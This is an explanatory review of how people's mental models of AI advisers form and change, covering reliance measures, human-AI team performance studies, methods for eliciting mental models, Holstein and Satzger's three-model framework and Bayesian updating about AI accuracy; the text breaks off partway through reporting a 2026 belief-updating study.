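# How working with AI advice changes decision-makers' mental models, and how those models can be designed

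## What a mental model is and how researchers measure one

A mental model is a person's simplified internal picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do and decide how to act. Doctors, loan officers and many others now make decisions using recommendations from an AI, and each of them has a mental model of that AI, which includes what information it uses, how often it errs and which cases it gets wrong. Using the AI changes both this mental model and what the person knows about the work itself.

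In an invented but ordinary case, a hospital doctor starts using a program that predicts which patients will be back in hospital within a month of going home. In her first week, she has a leaflet and a general impression that computers are good at this sort of thing. She assumes the program uses the whole chart, and she follows most of its recommendations. By spring, she has seen it miss several patients who lived alone and could not manage their pills, and she has worked out that it receives no data on such things. She now overrides it for patients like that. She has also seen it flag patients she thought were fine but who then came back, and most of them had been in hospital several times the year before. By the end of the year, she asks about earlier admissions first, even when the program is down. She has changed her picture of both the program and why patients return. Some of what she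 learned may be wrong, since a handful of patients is not much evidence, and an update to the program could make part of it out of date.

### Where the idea comes from

Kenneth Craik, a British psychologist, proposed in 1943 that people think with "small-scale models" of reality, which let them try out an action mentally before taking it. Philip Johnson-Laird built a theory of reasoning on mental models in the early 1980s. Donald Norman, who studied how people use machines, found that ordinary users' mental models are messy, with partial descriptions, shortcuts, large gaps and a lot of uncertainty, according to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2022). His example is a person who presses the clear key on a calculator many more times than necessary. Because the extra presses do no harm, the person has no reason to question the belief behind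 them.

Mental models are messy because a full picture of a complicated system takes more effort than anyone can spare during a working day. People simplify and try not to lose much performance. A mental model can be wrong in many places and still be useful, but people run into trouble when a case depends on something their model leaves out.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of knowledge that a mental model may contain. Functional knowledge is about how a system behaves. The doctor has it when she expects the system to rate a patient with a clean record "low risk". Structural knowledge is about how the system works inside, for example that it adds up weighted entries from the patient's record and that no entry covers living arrangements. A person can have either kind without the other. For example, an engineer who could draw the whole neural network may not know which patients it misjudges.

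Structural knowledge is most useful in situations the user has never met. If the doctor knows that the record has no entry for home circumstances, she can work out that the program will also miss a man whose wife, his only carer, died last week. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in their workshop proposal *MM/AI: Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, cite studies going back to 1984 in which understanding a system's inner workings improved people's performance, learning and memory and helped them transfer skills to other tasks. But the oldest of those studies dealt with devices far simpler than a modern AI, and an accurate account of a large neural network may be too long or too abstract to help people predict its behaviour.

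Clinicians mostly ask for functional knowledge of AI systems. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use the output and what to do about it, while the experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians also developed their own working knowledge by trying the systems in practice. Sixteen interviews are limited evidence, and people don't always ask for what would help them. Still, the study suggests that the information in an AI's documentation can be quite different from what users need in their mental model.

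*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2024) defines a person's mental model of an AI that gives advice as their beliefs about the AI and their expectations of what will happen when they use it. People have some of these beliefs and expectations before they first use the AI. In the studies the paper reviews, people preferred human judgement when the stakes were high, especially in moral choices about life and death, and preferred an AI for tasks that seemed objective. The doctor therefore began the first week with some beliefs about the AI already. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adopts a definition that focuses on errors. It covers the AI's strengths, its weaknesses and its error boundary, which separates the cases the AI gets right from those it gets wrong.

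### The cycle of an advised decision

The decisions discussed here all follow the same steps. A person receives a case, such as a patient, a loan application or a scan. The AI gives a recommendation, perhaps with a confidence score or an explanation, and the person makes the final decision. An outcome may follow, and the person may learn of it. The person then starts the next case with a slightly different mental model.

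Decision-makers don't always learn the outcome, and their own decisions can change it. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The doctor finds out when a patient returns to her hospital, but not when the patient goes to another one. Suppose the program flags a patient as high risk, she arranges a visiting nurse, and the patient stays well. The program now looks wrong, though its warning may have kept the patient out of the hospital.

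Studies differ in when the person sees the AI's advice. In a concurrent design, the recommendation is on the screen from the start. In a sequential design, the person commits to an answer, then sees the advice and may revise. Psychologists used the sequential design to study advice between humans long before it was used with AI, and called it the judge-advisor system. A large advantage of the sequential design is that the researcher knows what the person would have decided alone.

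### Reliance, and when it is appropriate

Reliance means acting on the AI's recommendation. It is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude, so a person can have one without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. Overreliance is following wrong advice, underreliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

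Whether people can tell good AI advice from bad depends on the kind of errors the AI makes. Schemmer and colleagues separate random errors from systematic ones. If the errors are random, they argue, nobody can tell good advice from bad, so the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average and never follow it if it is worse. This is a little too strong, because a doctor with a decisive lab result can rightly override an AI even if its errors show no pattern. If the errors are systematic, a person who has learned the pattern can do better than either the AI or their own unaided judgement, which is why a mental model of the AI's errors is worth having.

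The easiest way to measure reliance is to count how often the final decision matches the advice. This is a poor measure, because it also counts every case in which the person would have given the same answer anyway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two common repairs. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

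weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 60% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 10/40, or 0.25. Both measures show how far people move, but not whether they were right to move.

Schemmer and colleagues look only at cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree. To illustrate the arithmetic with made-up numbers, suppose a radiologist answers one yes-or-no question about each of 100 scans, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision.

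| First answer | AI's advice | Scans | What the radiologist does | Name of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer in all 60 | Outside the measures |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 12, keeps the wrong answer in 8 | 12 correct AI reliance, 8 incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Keeps the right answer in 9, switches in 3 | 9 correct self-reliance, 3 incorrect AI reliance |
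| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Keeps the answer in all 8 | Outside the measures |

The first measure, relative AI reliance, is how often the person switches to the AI's advice when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Here that is 12 out of 20 cases, or 0.60. The second, relative self-reliance, is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Here that is 9 out of 12 cases, or 0.75. A perfect score is 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse.

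Alone, this radiologist gets 72 scans right and the AI gets 80. Together they get 81. Perfect judgement in the 32 cases where they disagreed would have brought them to 92, so they missed most of the possible gain, and the two measures show where. The radiologist accepted wrong advice in 11 of the 20 cases where the AI erred, but in 8 of those she had already made the same mistake. The older way of counting includes all 11, which makes her seem severely overreliant. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference also matters ethically, because leading a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis is worse than failing to correct a wrong one.

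Measuring reliance this way requires recording a person's answer before they see the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them used a design with two or more steps. Many real interfaces show the advice without asking for a first answer, and people who have just committed to an answer may be less ready to abandon it than people who have not. Researchers have also not agreed on a single measure. Ten of the 22 studies used the older counting method, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two measured how far the technology dominates the person, for better or worse. Twenty studies relied on lay participants. Raees and Papangelis also note that few researchers follow how reliance develops over time, which leaves a gap in research on how a year of advice affects a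 doctor.

Overreliance is common in recent experiments too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation and 37.7% of the time when it came with one.

### What combining people and AI has achieved so far

On average, a person working with an AI does worse than the better of the two working alone. If people knew when to follow the AI and when to override it, the combination should beat both. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better, the person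 or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In this second comparison, g was −0.27 for tasks in which people chose among fixed options and 0.19 for tasks in which they created something, though chance could explain the gain on creation tasks.

That work covered mostly older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 run includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. As before, people with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the result does not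 prove that the shortfall has grown, but it does show that the shortfall persists with more capable AI.

One experiment in the 2024 collection suggests that bad mental models may be why some people and AIs do worse together than the better of the two does alone. The researchers gave people three tasks with the same interface, the same participant pool and an AI that was equally accurate on each. On one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. On another, classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Across the 2024 collection, the combination did better than the stronger party alone when that was the human (g = 0.46) and worse when it was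 the AI (g = −0.54).

Steyvers and Kumar point out that combining a person with an AI can fail for two reasons. The person may rely on the AI at the wrong moments. Or there may be nothing to gain, because one party is so much better, or their errors overlap so much, that even ideal reliance would not help. For example, someone who is right about hotel reviews 55% of the time, when guessing would score 50%, can add little to an AI that is right 73% of the time. Researchers can tell the two failures apart by statistically combining the person's and the AI's separate answers and checking whether the result is more accurate than the person's final decisions. If it is, the person missed a possible gain. Without that comparison, a negative g shows that the combination underperformed but not why. A lack of possible gain cannot explain all of the hotel-review result, because people would have scored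 73% by following the AI every time, and they would have done so if they had understood how much better it was than they were.

### Getting a mental model out of someone's head

Researchers can observe reliance on AI advice directly, but they can study mental models only indirectly. Norman insisted on distinguishing four things: the system, the engineers' description of it, the user's mental model, and the researcher's picture of that mental model. Papers on users' mental models can report only the researcher's picture of them.

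Interviews are the most open method. A researcher can ask the doctor what information she thinks the program uses, follow up on an odd answer and discover a belief that no questionnaire would have listed. But people can report only what they can put into words, and they may not act on what they say they believe about an AI. The questions can also change what people think. Andrews and colleagues give the example of asking how trustworthy an AI is, which may make a user more sceptical of it.

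In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they work. This captures their reasoning as it happens, before memory simplifies it, but talking takes attention away from the task, and participants tend not to mention automatic habits. In teach-back, participants explain the system as if teaching it to someone else. This quickly exposes gaps in their understanding because they have to connect each step to the next. However, fluent speakers can still hide gaps, and shy speakers can seem to know less than they do.

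Drawing and card sorting depend less on verbal fluency. A participant who sketches the program as a box connected to the patient's chart, the hospital's billing system and "the internet" reveals a structural belief that might never have come up in conversation. Sketches are much worse at capturing functional knowledge, since there is no obvious way to draw a belief like "usually right, except about people who live alone".

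Comprehension scales ask participants to rate a statement such as "I understand how the system reaches its decisions" from 1 to 7. They are easy to administer and compare, but they measure the feeling of understanding, which is unreliable. Psychologists call this problem the illusion of explanatory depth, after work by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises the finding that people think they know how a bicycle or a zipper works, but their confidence collapses when someone asks for a detailed explanation.

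Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who use explanations of an AI. They tested non-technical users, 40 in a supervised study and 107 crowd workers in an online one. Participants saw spreadsheet-like explanations of single predictions and had to work out from these how the AI behaved in general. The explanations were produced with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers examined it, so the first rating alone would have suggested that the explanations worked.

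People also don't always realize afterwards that they were wrong. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller et al., 2019) describes "knowledge shields", arguments that learners produce to protect a simplified belief from evidence against it. Beliefs also support each other. A user who is sure that the AI reads the whole chart can blame each miss on sloppy charting, and a researcher who asks only about the misses won't discover that underlying belief.

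Self-reports are no better as a stand-in for behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on the AI with what they did. The correlation between reported reliance and following the AI's advice was 0.425. People who reported more reliance tended to follow the advice more, but the scale accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

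Prediction tests avoid the problem by making people use their mental models. The researcher shows a new case and asks what the AI will recommend, or whether its recommendation will be right. Making these predictions is close to the skill people need when deciding whether to override an AI. Paying participants for accuracy can improve their answers. In a 2023 study by Kelly and colleagues, participants predicted an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more for closer predictions.

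Scores on these tests can also be misleading. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a participant who predicts "right" for every case scores 80% without learning anything about where it fails, so the researcher needs plenty of cases that the AI gets right and plenty that it gets wrong. When asked to predict the AI's recommendation, a participant can simply solve the case and assume that the AI agrees, which works well as long as the AI is mostly correct. A good score also doesn't show why the participant predicted well. The doctor who has noticed that the program misses patients who live alone may score the same as the doctor who knows that the data have no entry for living alone, until the hospital adds that entry.

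Researchers can also infer the mental model from behaviour, without asking questions, by tracking which recommendations people override or where they look on the screen. People then don't have to describe their own thinking. But tiredness, stress and workload also affect behaviour, so a doctor who accepts 20 recommendations in a row may be tired rather than convinced that the AI is right.

In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. They found that the type of system and the customs of each research community shaped the choice of method more than any theory of what a mental model is. This was especially true for predictive and explainable AI, which is the kind that gives advice, and for self-driving and driver-assistance systems. The studies also had two different aims. Some evaluated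 what users know about a particular system, and others collected lay theories about a whole class of systems, such as what people think voice assistants are. The review also found the older distinction between functional and structural knowledge too narrow, since many people understand an AI by analogy with something else or as a kind of person. For example, a user who thinks of the AI as a keen junior colleague will predict that it will try hard and admit when it is lost. Some of this user's predictions will be false in ways that neither a diagram of the system nor a test of its typical outputs would reveal.

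Two papers can therefore both report that users "understood the AI" when one used a rating scale and the other a prediction test. Given Chromik and colleagues' result, readers should not treat these as the same finding. Comparing mental models over time is harder still. Some psychologists hold that mental models grow gradually, others that they change in spurts, when a new picture replaces the old one. A single measurement cannot show which view is right, and Sanchez, Yun and colleagues list how to capture such change among the open questions for their workshop. But repeated measurement can change what is being measured, because a doctor asked every month which patients the program misses will soon start looking for them.

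## Three mental models and the design features meant to develop them

Holstein and Satzger (2025) argue in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper for the International Conference on Information Systems, that most research on AI advice ignores how users' mental models change and how a designer could improve them. Researchers redesign the AI, or the way people work with it, and assume that the decision-maker stays "fixed". When people decide badly, researchers tend to blame mental load, lack of expertise or thinking style, and rarely ask what people have learned from months of using the AI.

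The complaint is slightly unfair, since the paper cites experiments in which explanations changed what people believed. Holstein and Satzger call these isolated efforts, and they are right as far as long-term use goes.

The problem is also newer than computerised advice. Older decision support systems ran on rules that experts had written down, so a user who knew the work could usually follow the system's logic. A neural network finds its own patterns in data, so its users have to learn about the AI as well as the work. Holstein and Satzger worry that users who learn about the AI may gradually come to judge cases the way it does, and then repeat its mistakes instead of catching them. They therefore want users to understand the AI without starting to think like it.

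### Three mental models in one decision

Holstein and Satzger divide what a user needs to know into three mental models. The domain model is the user's understanding of the task and of what the data show about the world, including which patterns are noise and what causes what. The model of the AI covers how the AI turns inputs into recommendations and when these are reliable. Complementarity awareness is the user's understanding of where their own judgement is better or worse than the AI's, and when to get help from elsewhere.

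Their example is an engineer who looks for anomalies in a manufacturing process with an AI that raises alarms. When an alarm goes off, she knows from her model of the AI that a sudden drop in temperature followed by a gradual rise triggered it. From her domain model, she recognises that the likely cause is somebody opening the windows in winter, which does not affect product quality in this factory. She dismisses the alarm because her complementarity awareness gives her the confidence to override the AI.

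Without a mental model of the AI, she would see only an alarm. She knows about the windows but would have no reason to think of them, so she might check every machine on the line. After a few such searches, she might stop taking the alarms seriously. Holstein and Satzger link poor understanding of an AI's reasoning to underreliance and to refusal to adopt the system.

An engineer with a weak domain model would know which readings triggered the alarm but not what they meant. She couldn't tell an open window from a failing heater, so she would probably stop production to be safe. Holstein and Satzger compare this to people who can't spot a language model's plausible but false statements (hallucinations) because they don't know the subject well enough.

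If she lacked complementarity awareness, she might suspect the windows but still defer to the AI because it is usually right. Or, after being right about the windows, she might start dismissing alarms about worn bearings, which the AI detects better than she does.

Complementarity awareness may not add anything in this example. If the engineer knows that temperature set off the alarm, and that the windows explain the temperature, she already has a good reason to override it. Complementarity awareness is more useful when she has no such reason. Suppose a machine sounds wrong to her, the AI reports nothing, and her past hunches about sounds were right one time in five. Her record is knowledge about herself, which neither of the other two mental models contains. The example also doesn't show how people acquire the three mental models, which the framework is supposed to explain, because the engineer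 has all of them before the alarm goes off.

### The information that is supposed to build them

To develop each mental model, Holstein and Satzger pair it with a mechanism, a kind of information that users receive while they decide. Each mechanism has two forms.

Data contextualization develops the domain model. In the direct form, the system displays the data through charts, distributions or correlations. The engineer might see two years of temperatures plotted against defects, and notice that sharp winter dips don't lead to more faulty products. In the mediated form, an algorithm first looks for patterns, for instance by grouping similar past alarms. The idea rests on Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which distinguishes noticing the relevant parts of a situation, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. Holstein and Satzger claim only that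 data contextualization helps with noticing and understanding. They add that the display has to fit the decision, because a factory records far more variables than anyone can take in.

Reasoning transparency develops the mental model of the AI. It is intrinsic when the AI is simple enough to read, like a short decision tree with a rule about how fast the temperature may fall. It is mediated when a separate technique approximates the reasoning of an AI that is too complex to read. Examples include SHAP, the method behind the explanations that Chromik and colleagues tested, and tools that let users change an input and see the effect on the recommendation.

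The theory behind this mechanism comes from robotics. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, describes a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors. A person who knows this can take over more of the navigation after learning that someone has tampered with the sensors. Holstein and Satzger take from Lyons mainly the principles by which a system decides and the limits of what it can do. Lyons also wanted users to know the robot's purpose, its current goal and progress, and what it has registered about its surroundings. In Lyons's account, the robot should show that it has registered who does which job and whether its human partner is tired or overloaded. Some of this matters for advice too. If the makers of an alarm system tuned it to miss nothing, it will raise many false alarms, and an explanation of any single alarm won't reveal how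 it was tuned.

Performance feedback develops complementarity awareness. Individual feedback shows users how often they were right and on which kinds of case. Comparative feedback puts their record next to the AI's. The engineer might learn that she is right about nine in ten temperature alarms and the AI about six in ten, with the figures reversed for vibration alarms. The underlying theory is metacognition, psychologist John Flavell's 1979 account of how people know and monitor their own thinking. Without outside feedback, people often badly misjudge their own performance.

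Holstein and Satzger turn the pairings into three propositions. People who see the context of the data while deciding will understand the task better. People who see the AI's reasoning will understand the AI better. People who see how they and the AI have performed will know better when to trust themselves. They also predict in each case that the person and the AI will then perform better together. Each prediction about learning could be true even if the one about performance is false.

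### Where the division comes from

Psychologists studying human teams distinguished several mental models long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In 1993, Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed that a team works best when its members share four models, covering the equipment, the task, how the team interacts, and each member's skills and weaknesses. Later researchers merged the four into taskwork (equipment and task) and teamwork (interaction and members). Holstein and Satzger treat the domain model as taskwork and the other two as teamwork.

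*Team mental models and team performance* (Lim and Klein, 2006) is a field study of 71 newly formed combat teams in the Singapore army. Ten weeks after the teams formed, each soldier read 14 statements about equipment and procedures and rated, from 1 to 7, how closely the statements in each of the 91 possible pairs were related. The soldiers then did the same with 14 statements about how team members deal with each other. Software converted each soldier's ratings into a network of linked ideas. The similarity score was the share of links that teammates had in common, and the accuracy score was the overlap between their networks and the combined network of three experienced captains. Three weeks later, assessors rated the teams on six jungle exercises, such as laying an ambush and evacuating the injured.

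Teams with more accurate taskwork mental models performed better (a correlation of 0.42), and so did teams whose members had more similar ones (0.29). For teamwork mental models, the correlations were 0.23 for accuracy and 0.21 for similarity. These correlations are modest to moderate, and they don't prove that the mental models caused the results, since keener soldiers might both agree with the captains and fight better. Among earlier studies, one found that accuracy helped performance and two found no direct link.

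Only part of this research carries over to AI advice. Soldiers in an ambush have no time to talk, so it helps if they think alike. Holstein and Satzger want users to keep their judgement separate from the AI's, so the results on accuracy support their framework but the results on similarity don't. The model of the AI is also hard to classify. Team research counts knowledge of equipment as taskwork, so this model belongs under teamwork only if the AI is a teammate, and users don't always see it as one.

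### Two other accounts

Researchers in the Netherlands had that last difficulty in their own experiments, where people tended to treat a robot partner as a tool. They study co-learning, the process in which people and AI systems adapt to each other and learn together over time. Van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) write in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* that the partners have to learn about the task, themselves, each other and how to divide the work. This list splits complementarity awareness into knowing one's own strengths and working out who does what. The split makes sense for a robot that acts by itself, but someone who receives advice still makes every decision and so has less work to divide.

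Van den Bosch and colleagues also separate emergent learning, which comes from ordinary experience working together, from intentional learning, which comes from situations designed to teach. Holstein and Satzger say that mental models change through continuous interaction, but all three of their mechanisms are things a designer adds. They don't separately explain what the engineer learns just by watching alarms turn out to be true or false.

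*Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) cites Holstein and Satzger but divides the user's knowledge differently, into three layers. The system layer covers how generative AI works: it produces likely answers instead of fixed ones, nobody can fully inspect it, and its abilities change with each version. The collaboration layer covers how people write prompts and divide the work with the AI. The metacognitive layer covers how people think of the AI, for example whether they mistake fluent writing for understanding.

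The accounts line up roughly like this:

| Holstein and Satzger | Research on human teams | Co-learning | Three layers for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model | Taskwork | The task | No layer of its own |
| Model of the AI | Teamwork | The partner | System layer |
| Complementarity awareness | Teamwork | Oneself, and the division of work | Collaboration and metacognitive layers |

It is odd that this layer is missing, because users need to know the subject to notice that a plausible answer is false. But Saßmannshausen and Wagener reasonably think that users come to understand a large generative AI mostly by using it, because its workings are too opaque to inspect. Reasoning transparency can therefore help less, so they focus on users' habits instead.

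They propose seven practices for users. Before starting, users should list the likely errors, and afterwards they should check the answer against an independent source. They should decide in advance which parts of the job the AI will do, and record which version of the AI and of the prompt produced each piece of work. They should ask the same question in two different ways, then ask the AI to argue against its own answer. After each substantial task, they should write down which principle prevented a mistake. They should mark when friendly brainstorming ends and criticism begins, and when a long chat becomes muddled, they should start a new one with a summary of it.

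This account is also conceptual, and nobody has tested the seven habits as a set. The AI weaknesses the paper lists include miscounting the letters in a word and scoring below 2% on a hard mathematics benchmark, but those results describe systems from 2024. A user who had memorised the list would now underestimate the AI, which supports the paper's warning that knowledge of these systems goes out of date.

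### Mechanisms that serve two mental models

Holstein and Satzger pair each mechanism with one mental model, but the mechanisms overlap. They list feature importances, which are scores for how much each input mattered to the AI, as a form of data contextualization. But SHAP, their example of reasoning transparency, also produces these scores. An engineer who reads that a temperature drop contributed most to an alarm could correctly learn that the AI is sensitive to temperature, but also wrongly conclude that temperature drops cause defects in her factory. The display would then have improved her model of the AI but worsened her domain model.

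Measures of uncertainty also appear under both mechanisms, but here Holstein and Satzger do distinguish two kinds. A prediction may be uncertain because the data lack a variable that would help explain the outcome, such as whether the windows are open. Telling users this teaches them about the task. A prediction may also be uncertain because the AI has been trained on few similar cases, and telling users this teaches them about the AI. The distinction is sensible, but the engineer can't tell from "60% confident" on a screen which kind of uncertainty is meant.

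Their general answer is that the three mental models depend on each other, so each mechanism mainly affects one model and, through it, the others. They also ask for research on direct cross-effects, such as whether performance feedback teaches people about the task. This is reasonable, but it makes the propositions harder to refute, because if any mechanism may improve any mental model, almost any improvement fits. A stricter version would predict that each mechanism improves the mental model it targets more than the other two, which an experiment could refute.

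Holstein and Satzger also assume in their propositions that the information is good, which they acknowledge in their discussion. Misleading patterns in the data can give people a false domain model, an oversimplified explanation can distort their model of the AI, and feedback on a few atypical cases can make them too confident.

### Whether better mental models improve decisions

The claim about results is less certain than the claim about learning. Holstein and Satzger support it with research showing that experts, who have richer mental models than novices, also make better decisions. This is weak evidence because experts differ from novices in many other ways. A 2019 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues is more relevant because it found that people who understood an AI's error boundary worked better with it.

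The results of the co-learning experiment were less encouraging. Van den Bosch and colleagues had 45 people each work with a robot to rescue earthquake victims in a simple computer simulation. Each partner lacked some knowledge that the other had. The robot didn't know that mud slows movement, and the people didn't know that the robot could predict further earthquakes and would shelter in a doorway before they struck. One group could learn only from the robot's behaviour. If members of the other group didn't respond to that behaviour, they also received an explanation, then an instruction, and finally a prompt to think about what the robot was doing.

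The extra help improved understanding. Afterwards, 18 of the 23 people who received it knew how to tell that an earthquake was coming, compared with 8 of the 22 without it. Similarly, 20 of the 23 said they would stand in a doorway, compared with 9 of the 22. But the groups differed reliably on only one measure of team performance. People with the extra help were caught in the open less often, an average of 8.5 times compared with 11.1. The number of victims saved could not differ, because every team finished the mission. The group with extra help also reported more mental effort. An earlier study by the same researchers had also found better understanding without better performance.

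Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that the training was too short for participants' learning to improve their performance. Participants performed better only at sheltering from earthquakes, where their understanding had improved most. This suggests another explanation: a mental model can help only with decisions that depend on it, and a short, easy mission contains few of those. The robot acted as a partner rather than giving advice, so the result applies only loosely to AI advice. Still, evidence that users understand an AI better is not enough to show that they make better decisions with it.

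### What the framework leaves out, and what has tested it since

Holstein and Satzger admit that they treat decision-makers as much alike. Expertise, willingness to trust and preferences about how to receive information change what people take from the same display. Holstein and Satzger also leave out the organisation. A bonus for speed, a manager who dislikes overrides or a team that shares one AI could affect what the engineer learns. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) cites a recent review in which Bodamer and colleagues ask the whole field to pay more attention to context.

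Their answer is less convincing on training and learning from colleagues. They say these supplement the three mechanisms by changing how people interpret the system's information. But when a colleague says "ignore the temperature alarms in January, it's the windows", the engineer learns something about the task and the AI without using the display. Lyons, by comparison, named training and the interface as the two main ways to achieve transparency.

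The framework paper reports no experiment and calls for studies that follow users over time. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein's doctoral dissertation published in April 2026, connects the framework with five other papers. Three of these cover how contextual information affects what people delegate to an AI, how people rely on advice under different kinds of uncertainty, and how explanations can misinform. The framework paper already drew on the group's work on all three subjects, so these studies are closer to its foundations than to tests of it. The group has also begun work on one of the gaps. Holstein's staff page at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology lists a June 2026 conference paper on aligning incentives in human-AI collaboration.

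No published experiment seems to have compared all three mechanisms while measuring all three mental models and the quality of the joint decisions. Testing every combination of mechanisms would require eight groups, including one that receives none. The experiment would also have to run long enough for people to use what they had learned, and the rescue experiment may have been too short for that.

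## How beliefs about an AI's accuracy change with each success and failure

Users learn about an AI by seeing its recommendations turn out right or wrong, even when nobody has designed anything to teach them. The easiest part of this learning to measure is the share of recommendations a user expects to be right. This share is only a small part of the user's mental model, since it leaves out which cases the AI gets wrong. But users can report it after every case, and probability theory gives a standard for how it should change.

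### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose the doctor with the readmission program starts out believing that it is right about 70% of patients. How far one mistake should lower that belief depends on how much evidence she has behind it. An impression from a leaflet should give way quickly, while a belief formed over hundreds of patients should hardly move. The benchmark expresses the strength of her prior as a number of past cases, S. If her prior is p, then after c successes and f failures she should believe

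new belief = (S × p + c) / (S + c + f)

A user who starts with an estimated accuracy of p = 0.70 and a prior strength of S = 10 reasons as if she had already seen seven successes and three failures, and she adds each new outcome to the count. One failure lowers her estimate to 7/11, or about 0.636. A user who adjusts only half as far ends near 0.668. This smaller adjustment is called conservative updating, which the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968.

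Statisticians call the formula the Beta-Bernoulli benchmark. A Bernoulli trial has two possible outcomes and a fixed chance of each, and the beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about that chance. The table shows how much S affects the formula's result when the prior is 0.70.

| Strength of the prior (S) | After one success | After one failure | After three successes in ten cases |
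|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

If the program is right only 30% of the time, ten typical cases contain three successes. A perfect reasoner with S = 10 would then believe 0.50, which is still far too high, and would need about 70 cases in total to come within five points of the truth. A user who updates half as much would be at 0.60 after the ten cases. A wrong belief after ten cases therefore doesn't prove bad reasoning. Before criticising how people update, a researcher has to find out how strongly they held their priors.

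Successes and failures also move the benchmark belief by different amounts. At a belief of 0.70 with S = 10, a failure lowers it by 6.4 percentage points and a success raises it by only 2.7, because the failure is more surprising. At 0.95, a failure lowers it by 8.6 points and a success raises it by less than half a point. Someone who loses more confidence after an error than they gain after a correct answer may therefore be reasoning well.

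The formula assumes that the AI's accuracy stays the same and that every case is equally informative, so the order of the outcomes doesn't affect the final belief. Three failures followed by seven successes should leave the doctor with the same belief as seven successes followed by three failures.

### Updating at half speed

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) compared people with this benchmark in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited 240 adults in the United States, who each did ten trials of each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a day's travel, and answering questions about pictures. The same AI assistant helped with all three. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks.

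On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. This is much better feedback than most people get at work, where they never learn some of the outcomes.

To estimate S, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe about the AI if its next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. A participant at 70 who replies "73" and "64" has an S of about 10, because the formula gives those values when S is 10. One who replies "71" and "69" has a much larger S. Each participant's own forecast therefore determines the benchmark for how far their belief should move.

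Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as the benchmark prescribed. Biswas and colleagues measured this as a slope, the reported change in belief for each point of prescribed change, so a slope of 1 would be perfect Bayesian updating. The slope was 0.52 for participants whose hypothetical answers were fully coherent, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under looser inclusion rules.

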